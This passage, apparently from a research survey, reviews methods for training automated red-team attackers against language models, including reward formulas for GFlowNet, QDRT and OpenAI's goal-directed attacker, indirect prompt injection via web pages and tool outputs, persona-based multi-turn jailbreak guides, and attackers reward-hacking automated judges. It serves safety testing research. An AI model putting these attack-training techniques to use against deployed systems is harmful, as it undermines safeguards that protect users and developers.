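In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) traced some of the remaining collapse to errors in the estimate of Z. They removed Z by comparing prompts in pairs. In the example with β = 1, the attacker should write A nine times for every eight times it writes B, whatever the sum of all the rewards. They also ignored pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise, and gave no reward to prompts containing very improbable words.

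The fluency filter was essential, because the classifier gave gibberish a modest toxicity score and attackers learned to exploit it. Without any constraint on fluency, attackers trained with either loss found no successful attacks. With the filter, attackers trained with the old loss found 67 distinct attacks, and those trained with the new loss found 108. Ignoring near-ties raised the second figure to 121.

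In their main experiment, which targeted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Kwon and colleagues sampled 1,024 prompts from each attacker and clustered the successful ones by embedding similarity.

| Attacker | Successful prompts | Clusters among them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples, no training | 2.5% | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 36.8% | 4 |
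| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The untrained attacker succeeded only about 26 times but found more clusters than three of the trained ones. Stable-GFlowNet, the new flat attacker, found four times as many clusters as Rainbow Teaming, which has explicit goals because it prompts a fixed language model to fill a grid of topics and styles. Stable-GFlowNet was also trained and Rainbow Teaming was not, so the comparison does not show that goals are unhelpful. When Kwon and colleagues tried the prompts on Gemma3-4B-Instruct, the lead narrowed to 35 clusters against 31.

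The clusters group texts by similarity, not by kind of harm, so all 134 could in principle concern a few harms. In a second test, which did not use clustering, Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse one attacker's prompts, then attacked it with another's. Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 22.5% of the time against a target trained on the older GFlowNet's prompts, while the reverse attack succeeded 0.03% of the time. Stable-GFlowNet had clearly found weaknesses that the older attacker missed, but this test does not measure how many kinds there were.

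### Changing the target during training

Yun and colleagues looked at kinds of harm using Llama Guard 2, a classifier that assigns harmful exchanges to 11 hazard categories. The older GFlowNet's prompts were fairly far apart by embedding distance, but the examples printed in the paper are all requests to find out where someone lives. Yun and colleagues therefore proposed a categorical distance, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall into different categories. This score stays at zero if an attacker only rewords a request without changing its category.

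Their remedy is to train the target at regular intervals to refuse the successful prompts collected so far, so those prompts stop earning reward. They also reset the attacker to its original state and empty its store of past prompts. After several rounds, they train a final attacker to imitate the successful prompts from every round. No one specifies a goal, but retraining the target works like an automatic curriculum for the attacker, because each round leaves only the failures that earlier rounds did not find or could not fix.

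The method found attacks in 6 of the 11 categories with the same number of queries to the target and about 6% more training time, whereas Yun and colleagues describe the earlier methods as converging on one category. A Qwen target trained to refuse the plain GFlowNet's prompts still failed on 31.28% of the new attacker's prompts, though this figure varied widely between the three runs. A target trained to refuse the new attacker's prompts failed on 0.07% of the plain GFlowNet's. About 77% of the new prompts also worked on the original target, so flaws introduced by the refusal training cannot alone explain their success.

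This is the best evidence here that a flat attacker can reach several kinds of failure, and its measure counts kinds of failure instead of differences in wording. But five categories remained empty, and none of the competing attackers received goals. A category also counts as found after a single prompt, so an attacker with 95% of its prompts in one category and 1% in each of five others covers as many categories as one that divides its prompts evenly among six, although its categorical distance is about 0.10 instead of 0.83. The count also depends on what the judge accepts as a failure, and the printed example for specialized advice, one of the six categories, is an ordinary question about how to treat tetanus.

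Updating the target does not always keep an attacker's attacks varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and its target in alternation for 12 rounds, rewarding the attacker only for success and never resetting it. Each prompt to the attacker named a harmful behaviour to elicit, so this attacker had explicit goals, but its attacks still became less varied. Across the three runs, its success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the average distance between attacks on the same behaviour fell to 61–63% of its original value. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), found that updating the target delayed this loss of variety, but the attackers had still converged by the 24th iteration. In Active Attacks, resetting the attacker may therefore matter as much as updating the target.

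## OpenAI's two-step attacker of 2024

Tava's attackers had goals but no reward for variety. In two of the three runs, the variety of their attacks rose to between 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting level before falling, so a shorter run would have missed the decline. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI built an attacker that combined goals with separate rewards for variety. Their paper is the most direct test of choosing goals separately from pursuing them, because it compares goal-directed attackers with ordinary reinforcement learning and with novelty rewards on the same target, GPT-4 Turbo. The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and started from a model without safety training, since a safety-trained model might have refused to write attacks.

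### Turning a list of goals into rewards

The proposer is a language model that is prompted for the task without being trained for it. For one experiment, Beutel and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a few sample goals and asked for 200 more. Each goal pairs an instruction, such as persuading the user to exercise daily, with a criterion for success, such as "urges daily exercise". For the other experiment, they took a public Anthropic dataset in which people try to get unsafe answers from a chatbot, and had a language model state the goal and criterion behind each attempt. The prompt asked for narrow criteria, such as explaining how to embezzle money rather than how to commit a crime. With the broader wording, one kind of crime could satisfy hundreds of goals.

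The attacker's prompt contains each goal's instruction and an example attack, usually a plain request that seldom works. The goal's criterion becomes a question for a judge model, such as "Does this text urge daily exercise?", and the reward is the probability the judge gives to "yes". A single attacker trains on all the goals, so the tester doesn't need a separate attacker or a specially trained classifier for each kind of failure. The list of goals stays fixed during training, so there is no automatic curriculum.

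### A reward with four factors

The full version of the attacker makes five attempts at each goal during training. After each one, it learns whether the attack worked and whether it was too similar to earlier attempts, and then receives a request for a different attack on the same goal. The reward for each attempt is

R = R_success × R_example × R_different × R_length.

- R_success is the judge's score for the target's reply.
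- R_example is higher the closer the attack stays to the example in the prompt. It applies only to the first attempt.
- R_different is higher the less the attack resembles the most similar earlier attempt. It applies from the second attempt onwards.
- R_length falls from about 1 to about 0.5 as attacks get longer.

A simpler, single-step version makes one attempt per goal in training and therefore has no R_different.

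Beutel and colleagues found that multiplying the factors worked best, because the attacker could not earn a high reward without scoring well on all of them. Suppose one attack scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference, and another scores 0.5 for both. Their averages are equal, but their products are 0.09 and 0.25, so the balanced attack gets the higher reward. However, a single factor close to zero makes the whole product close to zero, which hurt training. This is why R_length never falls below 0.5.

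The example factor is an S-shaped function of the similarity between the two text embeddings. A similarity of 0.65 gives a factor of 0.27, 0.75 gives 0.5 and 0.85 gives 0.73. An exact copy of the example would get 0.92, but the examples rarely work, so the attacker must change them enough to succeed.

### Separating style from subject

A reward for distance between embeddings does not stop an attacker from reusing one style for every goal, because an embedding mixes what a text is about with how it is written. Beutel and colleagues therefore tried to remove the subject before comparing attacks. They took the embeddings of all the example attacks in a training batch and treated every direction those embeddings span as subject matter. If φ is the embedding of an attack and P is the matrix that projects it onto those directions, the part that remains is

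φ_style = φ − φP.

The reward for difference then compares only these remainders.

For example, suppose an embedding has four numbers, where the first two describe the subject and the last two describe the style, and the attacker's earlier attempt was (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0). The table gives 1 minus the similarity between that attempt and each of two new attempts.

| New attempt | Embedding | Difference, full embedding | Difference, style only |
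|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, new style | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | 0.36 | 1 |
| New subject, same style | (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.64 | 0 |

With the full embedding, the attacker gets more reward for abandoning its assigned subject than for finding a new way to pursue it. Removing the subject from the embedding reverses this. With real embeddings, however, the projection also removes some style, because the example attacks have a style of their own.

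### Prompt injection

The first experiment concerned indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the target reads during a task, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's request. Most of the goals were harmless, such as getting the target to add a certain link, image or phrase, answer an unrelated question, or write in an odd style. Beutel and colleagues trained the attackers on 4,664 web page examples and tested them on 1,102 examples with new goals, where the injected text appeared in the output of a software tool. This is a modest test of transfer. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's later paper on the same problem, includes this attacker among those trained "on narrow goals with few environments".

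Each attacker made ten attempts at every test goal. The table shows averages over those attempts, and the ± figures show the spread across three training runs.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Single-step | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.10 |
| Multi-step | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.04 |
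| Multi-step, rewarded for style | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |

Training raised the attacks' success rate at least 16-fold and barely reduced their overall diversity. The judge scored each attempt by its goal's own criterion, so the success rate also measures goal adherence. Between 32% and 42% of the trained attackers' attempts produced the specific behaviour requested.

Every attacker in the table had goals, so the experiment does not show what would have happened without them. No general classifier can recognize a successful injection, because a reply containing a link may be right for one user and wrong for another. The researchers therefore left out ordinary reinforcement learning and novelty rewards, which would have had no success score. Per-goal criteria provided that score and made training possible in this setting.

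The diversity score also does not show when an attacker repeats itself on the same goal. Beutel and colleagues compared attacks made at the same attempt number, so the score mainly reflects differences between goals. The prompted model scored highest even though, in most of the printed examples, its tenth attack on a goal was identical to its first. The single-step attacker also changed little between attempts in these examples, while the attacker rewarded for style reworded its requests. The multi-step attacks grew more diverse in later attempts, but their average diversity over all ten attempts was no higher than the single-step attacker's.

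### Unsafe replies

The second experiment used 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals from the Anthropic dataset. OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores a text for several categories of harm, was available as a general judge for this task. An attack counted as successful if the highest of these scores passed 0.5. The general judge made it possible to include a plain attacker, trained only on the general harm score and the length penalty, and one with the novelty rewards that Hong and colleagues had introduced. Beutel and colleagues then scored the trained attackers again using the criterion for each assigned goal, and the last column gives those results.

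| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success by general harm score | Success at the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 | not reported |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Novelty rewards | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Single-step | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.15 |
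| Multi-step | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Multi-step, rewarded for style | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.03 |

Measured by the general harm score, the goal-directed attackers succeeded 7 to 17 percentage points less often than the plain attacker but were five to eight times as diverse. The prompted model, whose prompts covered hundreds of different subjects, had a diversity score of 0.24. The goal-directed attackers kept about half of that diversity, compared with almost all of it in the injection experiment.

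As the last column shows, at best 15% of attacks produced the failure that the proposer had asked for, and the rate was only 3% for the more elaborate multi-step attackers. The trained attackers usually obtained some other harmful reply, although OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), describes an attacker trained to trick ChatGPT into giving each example of illicit advice on a list.

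The success rates from the two experiments are not comparable by the standard in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), because they estimate different quantities. Success meant meeting a specific request in the first experiment and passing a general threshold for harm in the second. When Beutel and colleagues counted only the best of the ten attempts at each goal in the second experiment, the difference between the plain and multi-step attackers disappeared, because both reached 100% by the general score.

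### Why the attackers ignored their goals

The four main factors were multiplied, but in the second experiment R_success was itself an average:

R_success = 0.5 × (score on the goal's criterion) + 0.5 × (general harm score).

Suppose an attacker knows a trick that always gets the full harm score but never meets the assigned goal, so it earns 0.5 every time. An attack on the assigned goal might earn 1 when it works and 0 when the target refuses, so it is the better choice only if it works more than half the time. For most goals, an attacker early in training has no attack that reliable. Beutel and colleagues observed that their attackers often pursued the general harm score and largely ignored the assigned goal. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* similarly warns that, without explicit goals, an attacker trained with a general safety classifier may learn to elicit only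 profanity, even if the classifier detects much else.

Multiplying the two scores would have made the trick worthless, but the reward would have stayed near zero until an attack satisfied both judges at once, which may happen too rarely for the attacker to learn anything. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplying the scores in a footnote but give no results for it.

Later work on training with several rewards treats this as a general problem. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists the weaknesses of a weighted sum, including sensitivity to the scale of each reward and interference between conflicting aims. *GDPO* (2026), a training method from Nvidia, compares attempts in groups and rescales each reward by its spread within the group before combining the rewards. Suppose 8 of 16 attacks get the full harm score and only one meets its goal. After rescaling, meeting the goal counts for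 nearly four times as much as causing general harm, because it is rarer. Rescaling might have kept OpenAI's attackers closer to their goals, although it can't help with a goal that no attack in the group reaches.

The multi-step attackers probably had lower adherence because less of their reward depended on the goal. The example factor applied only to their first attempt. After that, only the criterion's half of R_success rewarded them for pursuing the assigned goal, while the reward for difference rewarded them for moving away from their earlier attempts. In the printed examples, their tenth attempts concern crimes unrelated to the assignment. Rewarding only differences in style should have removed the incentive to change the subject, but adherence was 3% with or without that restriction, so the incentive cannot be the whole explanation.

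A low rate of adherence does not show how many separate goals an attacker reached. If the rates are averages over ten attempts at each of the 654 test goals, 15% means about 980 successes, which could come from anywhere between 100 and all 654 goals. The 3% rate means about 200 successes, from between 20 and 200 goals. The single-step attacker tended to repeat itself, which would put it towards the lower end of its range, so the multi-step attackers may have reached as many goals or more. Beutel and colleagues do not report the number of separate goals reached, although it is the closest measure of coverage their experiment could provide.

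### What made the attacks more diverse

The goal-directed attackers differed from the plain one in more than one way, so Beutel and colleagues trained further attackers on the second task with parts of the reward removed. The attacker trained without the example factor behaved much like the plain one, while the attacker that kept this factor but lost the criterion produced considerably more diverse attacks. Having the attacker make several attempts and rewarding differences between them increased diversity further but made the attacks slightly less successful. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

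Most of the gain from goals therefore came from keeping each attack close to an example text, and little came from checking whether the target did what the goal described. The proposer supplies the example, so the choice of goals still affected the attacks, but it changed what the prompts looked like more than which failures they caused. A prompt can stay close to an example about starting a quarrel and still draw a reply about fraud, which the general judge would accept.

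A useful control would be an attacker given equally varied example texts unrelated to any goal. If its attacks were just as diverse, the benefit would come from the varied starting points, and separating goals from attacks would contribute little. The injection experiment is better evidence that an attacker can follow goals, because the attacker had no general score it could raise as an easier way to earn reward. But that experiment also used a different kind of goal, so the reward may not explain all of the difference in adherence.

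### Variation between runs and errors by judges

Three runs are few for a method that, according to Beutel and colleagues, varies significantly from run to run and is sensitive to the design of the reward. The gap in diversity between the plain attacker (0.02 ± 0.02) and the single-step attacker (0.11 ± 0.01) is large compared with the spread, but the differences in success among the three goal-directed attackers are not. The novelty attacker's success rate of 0.69 ± 0.42 is an especially poor summary of its runs. If the second number is a standard deviation, two of the runs must have succeeded more than 85% of the time and the third about 20% of the time or less. A typical novelty run may therefore have been about as effective as a goal-directed one, with one failed run pulling down the average. Beutel and colleagues note that the novelty attacker's attacks still looked fairly uniform to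 a human reader, despite their higher diversity score.

Research on mathematical reasoning gives another reason to distrust distances between embeddings. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked people whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Rewording a solution often changed its embedding more than switching to a different approach did. They also found that some training methods designed to preserve diversity maintained the score they rewarded while the number of distinct approaches fell. In both of OpenAI's experiments, the multi-step attacker rewarded for style has the highest style diversity of the trained attackers, but it was trained to increase nearly the same quantity.

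The success rates also depend on automated judges. Beutel and colleagues used such judges for both training and evaluation, and warn of reward hacking. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used safety judges with human labels on replies to adversarial prompts, and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Another automated judge had already flagged all of those replies as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases, and the four judges did not include the Moderation API. But the errors were large enough to change conclusions. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

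Beutel and colleagues saw some anecdotal signs that narrow criteria reduce this problem, but such criteria do not eliminate it. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker against the safeguards of a financial-services system, with a success criterion for each goal. They picked out 274 attacks that the judge had credited as successes, even though its explanation suggested that the target had done something wrong other than what the goal specified. One of the researchers reviewed them all and confirmed that none had achieved the assigned goal. Because the team selected suspicious cases, the number does not show how common such errors are. A specialized classifier rejected 223 of the 274, but in a broader sample it also rejected about a third of the successes that the original judge had credited.

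These errors can also affect the goal generator. Liu and colleagues point out that theirs may propose a goal again after that goal has earned reward for the wrong failure. OpenAI's fixed list of goals avoids that feedback, but an attacker trained on it can still learn from mistaken rewards.

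## An attacker trained on a grid of risks and styles

OpenAI's attackers could get half of the success reward without producing the assigned failure. Wang and colleagues' Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT) gives very little reward for the wrong kind of failure. It also draws its goals from a grid instead of a written list. The grid comes from quality-diversity search, a family of methods that look for many different good solutions instead of a single best one.

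### MAP-Elites

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) described MAP-Elites, the method that most of this work builds on. The user picks a measure of performance and a few features that should vary. For a robot design, performance might be speed, and the features might be height and weight. The program divides each feature into ranges to form a grid, with one cell for tall, light robots, another for short, heavy ones, and so on.

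The search starts with some random designs. It then repeatedly picks a stored design, changes it at random and measures the speed, height and weight of the result. The new design goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower design. Go-Explore's archive works in much the same way, but stores game states instead of designs.

A changed design often falls in a different cell from its parent, so progress in one cell can help another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together produced better solutions in each cell than searching for each one separately. Some cells may stay empty, either because no such robot can exist or because the search failed to find it. Similarly, an empty cell in a grid of language-model failures may mean that the model has no such failure or that the search missed it.

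### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applies MAP-Elites to prompts, using a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. In each round, the program picks a stored prompt and a different cell, favouring cells whose current prompt works badly. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit the new risk and then the new style. A judge compares the target's replies to the new prompt and to the one already in that cell, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply. The proposer is therefore a sampling rule, and the achiever is a prompted model that receives no training.

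The method worked less well when the program wrote every prompt from scratch or rewrote old prompts only within their own cells.

Unlike MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming stores each prompt in the cell it was written for, without checking that the prompt belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this because a classifier might sort prompts wrongly and because it lets the program concentrate on weak cells. But it also means that one good prompt can fill many cells. To prevent this, the program discards rewrites that share too many word sequences with the original. Removing this filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the overlap between stored prompts, measured by Self-BLEU, from 0.42 to 0.79.

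With the filter, the classifier Llama Guard counted 95% of the stored prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B. A prompt counted only if the reply violated the risk category of the prompt's cell, so this figure measures adherence to the risk but not the style. OpenAI's best attacker achieved 15%, but that figure includes every attempt, while the 95% covers only the one prompt that survived in each cell after 2,000 rounds.

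The result also depends heavily on the judge. In a separate test, Samvelyan and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specific harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. Llama Guard classified attacks as successful for 41 of the behaviours, while the benchmark's own classifier did so for 7.

### How QDRT trains its attackers

QDRT trains attackers that can keep writing new prompts, whereas Rainbow Teaming produces a stock of them. QDRT's grid has 154 cells, which combine the 14 risk categories of Llama Guard 3 with 11 styles (Rainbow Teaming's ten, plus a plain request). The attackers are four copies of the small model GPT-2, trained as GFlowNets so that the probability of writing a prompt is proportional to its reward.

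Training begins with a set of existing prompts. The program sends each one to the target, and judges decide which cell the prompt reached. The attacker then learns to write each prompt when given its cell as the goal.

In the second stage, the program samples a risk category c and a style s as the goal. The attacker writes a prompt x, the target replies with y, and the reward is

r(c, s, x) = E[p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · h(x, y)].

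Here h is the harm score, the probability Llama Guard assigns to the reply being unsafe. The same classifier gives p(c | x, y), the probability that the harm belongs to the requested category. A second language model gives p(s | x), the probability that the prompt uses the requested style. E is an average over the replies the target might give to the same prompt.

Suppose the goal is a privacy violation through role play. The table gives invented scores for three attacks, assuming the target always replies the same way.

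| Result of the attack | Harm score | Probability of privacy | Probability of role play | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hateful reply, through role play | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Serious privacy violation, through misspelling | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Milder privacy violation, through role play | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The milder reply in the right cell gets more than twelve times the reward of the hateful one. If the reward were the average of the harm score and the category probability, much like OpenAI's, the hateful reply would get about 0.50 and the milder one 0.70, only 1.4 times as much.

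QDRT's archive gives the attacker examples to learn from while this product is still close to zero. It stores each prompt in the cell for the most probable category and style that the prompt reached. When a cell is full, the archive keeps the most harmful prompts. About half of the training steps use a stored prompt instead of a new one. In these steps, the program samples a goal and draws a prompt from the matching cell, even if the attacker wrote it for a different goal. If a prompt written to target privacy drew a hateful reply, the attacker can therefore learn from it how to elicit hate.

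Both this and the first stage of training resemble hindsight relabelling, but neither can teach the attacker about a cell that no prompt has reached.

Faldor, Chalumeau and colleagues (2024) had already combined these ideas for simulated walking robots in *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. The goal was a measured behaviour, such as the robot's final position. They multiplied the reward by exp(−d/L), where d is the distance between the requested and actual behaviour, and L sets how quickly the reward falls. A robot that missed by a distance L still earned 37% of the reward. Risk categories have no such distances between them, so an attacker that elicits the wrong category gets partial credit only to the extent that the judge is unsure.

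QDRT also divides the 11 styles among its four attackers, initially at random. Every 400 steps, it reassigns the styles in turns, each time giving an attacker the remaining style it currently produces most often. Wang and colleagues divided the grid by style because an attacker can usually apply a familiar style to a new risk more easily than it can apply a new style to a familiar risk.

### Results for three targets

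Wang and colleagues report two scores. Coverage is the share of the 154 cells that contain at least one prompt. The QD-Score is the sum of the highest harm score from each filled cell, so it can't exceed 154. The table gives coverage followed by QD-Score.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| Fine-tuning without goals | 60%, 52.2 | 69%, 51.9 | 73%, 80.0 |
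| Fine-tuning with goals | 75%, 64.0 | 83%, 66.3 | 82%, 101.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| GFlowNet | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| QDRT | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

The paper's headline improvements are 27.63% in coverage and 25.97% in QD-Score. These match QDRT's relative gains over the GFlowNet attacker, averaged across the three targets. QDRT filled about 21 percentage points more of the grid than the GFlowNet attacker, or 32 more cells.

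Almost all of the gain in QD-Score came from these extra cells. Dividing each QD-Score by the number of filled cells gives an average harm score of 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for the GFlowNet on Llama, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen. On average, QDRT's best attack for each combination of risk and style it reached was about as harmful as the GFlowNet's.

A prompt fills a cell whatever its harm score, so coverage can overstate the share of cells in which the target failed. Before any training, the benchmark prompts that Wang and colleagues started from filled 12% of the grid for Gemma, or about 18 cells. Their QD-Score was 2.2, an average of 0.12 per filled cell, so Gemma must have answered most of these prompts safely. The QD-Score is a better measure of failures, although it can't distinguish a few severe failures from many doubtful ones.

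In the original study, Rainbow Teaming filled all 100 cells of its grid, because each prompt went into the cell the program had requested. When Wang and colleagues ran it and had judges sort the prompts, it filled between 40% and 66% of their grid. Differences in the grid and starting prompts may explain part of the drop, but some prompts in the original grid were probably in the wrong cells.

### Separating the effect of goals

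Unlike the GFlowNet attacker, QDRT has goals, an archive sorted by cell, and four attackers instead of one. Comparing the two fine-tuned attackers in the table best isolates the effect of the goals, because neither had any reinforcement learning and they differed only in whether the training instruction named a cell. Naming the cell raised coverage by 15 points on Llama, 14 on Gemma and 9 on Qwen. With a more standard fine-tuning method, the gains were 12, 17 and 13 points.

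The attacker fine-tuned with goals covered slightly more cells than the GFlowNet on Llama and Qwen, and clearly more on Gemma. Much of the breadth therefore came from asking for each cell by name, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning and the rest of QDRT added 15 to 21 points of coverage and raised QD-Score by a large amount. Wang and colleagues give a single figure for each fine-tuned attacker, so how much these results vary between runs is unclear.

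They also built up the full system step by step against three smaller targets:

| Version | Attackers | Archive sorted by cell | Goals | Division of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | One | No | No | None |
| Several attackers | Four | No | No | None |
| With archive | Four | Yes | No | None |
| With goals | Four | Yes | Yes | Random, then fixed |
| Full QDRT | Four | Yes | Yes | Revised during training |

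Each version did better than the one above it on both scores, so the archive and the extra attackers helped even without goals. However, the fourth version introduced goals and divided the styles at the same time. An attacker that has to learn only two or three styles has an easier task, which may account for part of the improvement. Testing one attacker with goals for the whole grid would have separated the two effects, but the experiments did not include this. The number of attackers seems to matter little once there are at least two. On Gemma-2-9B, coverage was 96% with two attackers and 98% with four or eight.

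### Training and testing on the same grid

QDRT's training reward and its final scores use the same categories. The GFlowNet attacker received no reward for spreading its prompts over the grid, so it was at a disadvantage. The comparison shows that attackers can learn to fill a given grid, but it is weaker evidence that they find a wider range of failures by any other measure.

Wang and colleagues checked part of this problem by having Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that played no role in training, sort the finished prompts by style again. QDRT's QD-Score was 34%, 25% and 28% above the GFlowNet's on the three targets, compared with 27%, 22% and 29% before, so its lead evidently did not depend on the quirks of one style judge.

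The harm scores stayed the same, though, and Llama Guard had supplied both these and the category probabilities, which are two of the three factors in the reward. Samvelyan and colleagues had found this kind of arrangement risky. When they used Llama Guard's score to decide which prompts to keep, the success rate rose when measured by Llama Guard but was lower when measured by GPT-4, which they took as a sign of reward hacking. One of QDRT's printed examples suggests a similar problem. The reply to a garbled request about children's online profiles has a harm score of 0.998, although it begins as a plan for a children's creativity workshop.

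The choice of categories also determines what counts as broad coverage. Llama Guard 3 puts fraud, drugs, illegal weapons and hacking in a single category for non-violent crimes, while Rainbow Teaming's grid has a separate category for each. An attacker that elicited only advice on fraud could fill all 11 non-violent-crime cells in QDRT's grid, and eliciting the other three kinds of advice as well would not increase its coverage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that another set of styles would change the scores and leave a systematic comparison of taxonomies to future work.

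The attacker receives no separate credit for failures outside the grid, because the archive assigns every prompt to its most probable category and has no category for other failures. If a hidden instruction made the target add an unwanted link to an answer, as in OpenAI's injection experiment, Llama Guard would probably classify the answer as harmless and the attacker would receive almost no reward.

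Developers are also likely to have prepared for the categories on a published list. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming in practice, reports that defence teams who know the categories in advance often strengthen their systems against them, which makes those categories less useful to testers. It also reports that practical red teaming goes beyond predefined categories and relies on knowledge of the system's defences and users.

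A tester can group prompts by similarity instead of using a fixed list, but the similarity measure then determines which prompts count as different. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, ran an evolutionary search with two such measures: the distance between text embeddings, and a model's estimate of whether each prompt implied the other. With a clustering method that links prompts through chains of close neighbours, embeddings produced groups that mostly kept to one topic. The implication measure produced a few large groups that mixed topics, and the high-scoring prompts were mostly variations on a few of the starting prompts. The best prompts scored about the same with either measure, so the scores alone did not show this difference. More groups did not reliably mean more varied prompts, and the variety of the best prompts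 fell in every version of the search.

### A check with robot models

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) avoids one of these weaknesses by measuring diversity with a model that the search never used. The study tested three models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its method, Q-DEG, moves the objects, camera or light in a simulated scene, or alters colours, looking for scenes in which the robot often fails.

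Q-DEG records the robot model's internal activity at the start of each attempt and reduces it to two numbers, which place the attempt in a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Nobody has to list the kinds of failure, but the two numbers capture only about half of the variation in that activity. The search gets a larger reward for a failure in a cell where it has found few before.

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random changes to the scene and with a search that used the same optimizer but was rewarded only for failures. Each method had 3,200 attempts. They used a separate vision model to measure diversity as the distance between images of the scenes. Q-DEG's scenes were the most diverse for all three robot models. It found about as many failures as the failure-only search on two models and more on the third, which was the hardest to make fail.

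They then trained each robot model on its own successful attempts in the scenes each method had found, and tested it on held-out scenes. On the failure-only search's held-out scenes, training on Q-DEG's scenes raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 76%, compared with 48% after training on that search's own scenes. For π0.5, training on the search's own scenes worked better, giving 69% success compared with 58% for Q-DEG's. Averaged over all the test sets, training on Q-DEG's scenes gave the best results for every model, but one of those test sets consisted of Q-DEG's own scenes.

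Q-DEG gives no credit for scenes in which the robot failed all four attempts, because an occasional success shows that the task is possible. PAIRED uses its second student for the same purpose. The rule also excludes scenes in which the robot could succeed but almost never does, which may be the ones a tester most needs to know about.

These results support rewarding a search for reaching new cells. They do not show whether requesting a cell in advance helps, because Q-DEG, like the original MAP-Elites, assigns a scene to a cell only after trying it.

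## A two-level attacker for conversations

QDRT's attackers write a single prompt for a given kind of harm and style. In a conversation, an attacker can approach a forbidden subject gradually, but it may have to send several harmless-looking messages before it learns whether the approach works. Robots in a maze face a similar delay, and a hierarchy helps them mainly by improving exploration. *Automatic LLM Red Teaming* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) presents a hierarchical attacker for conversations, in which one policy decides how to continue the conversation and another writes the messages.

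### How the two levels divide the work

Each attack starts with a final goal σ, a harmful request from a benchmark. At turn t, the high-level policy reads σ and the conversation so far, s_t, and produces a guide g_t. The low-level policy reads s_t and g_t and writes the message a_t, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The target replies with v_t, and the high-level policy can change the guide at the next turn.

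Belaire and colleagues built two versions of the high level. The first picks from ten handwritten templates. Eight give the attacker a persona, such as a worried parent, a journalist or a chief executive, and the other two have it ask the target to clarify or explain its answers. The second version writes its own instruction of fewer than 25 tokens.

Only the high-level policy is meant to receive σ, but the guide often passes it to the low-level policy. Every template has a slot for the original request, and in one printed conversation the first written instruction restates the goal. The two levels therefore differ more in their tasks than in the information they receive.

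### Rewarding a whole conversation

The high-level policy learns to choose guides with a high value, defined as

Q₁(s_t, g_t, σ) = E[R(v_t) − R(a_t) + γ V₁(s_{t+1}, σ)].

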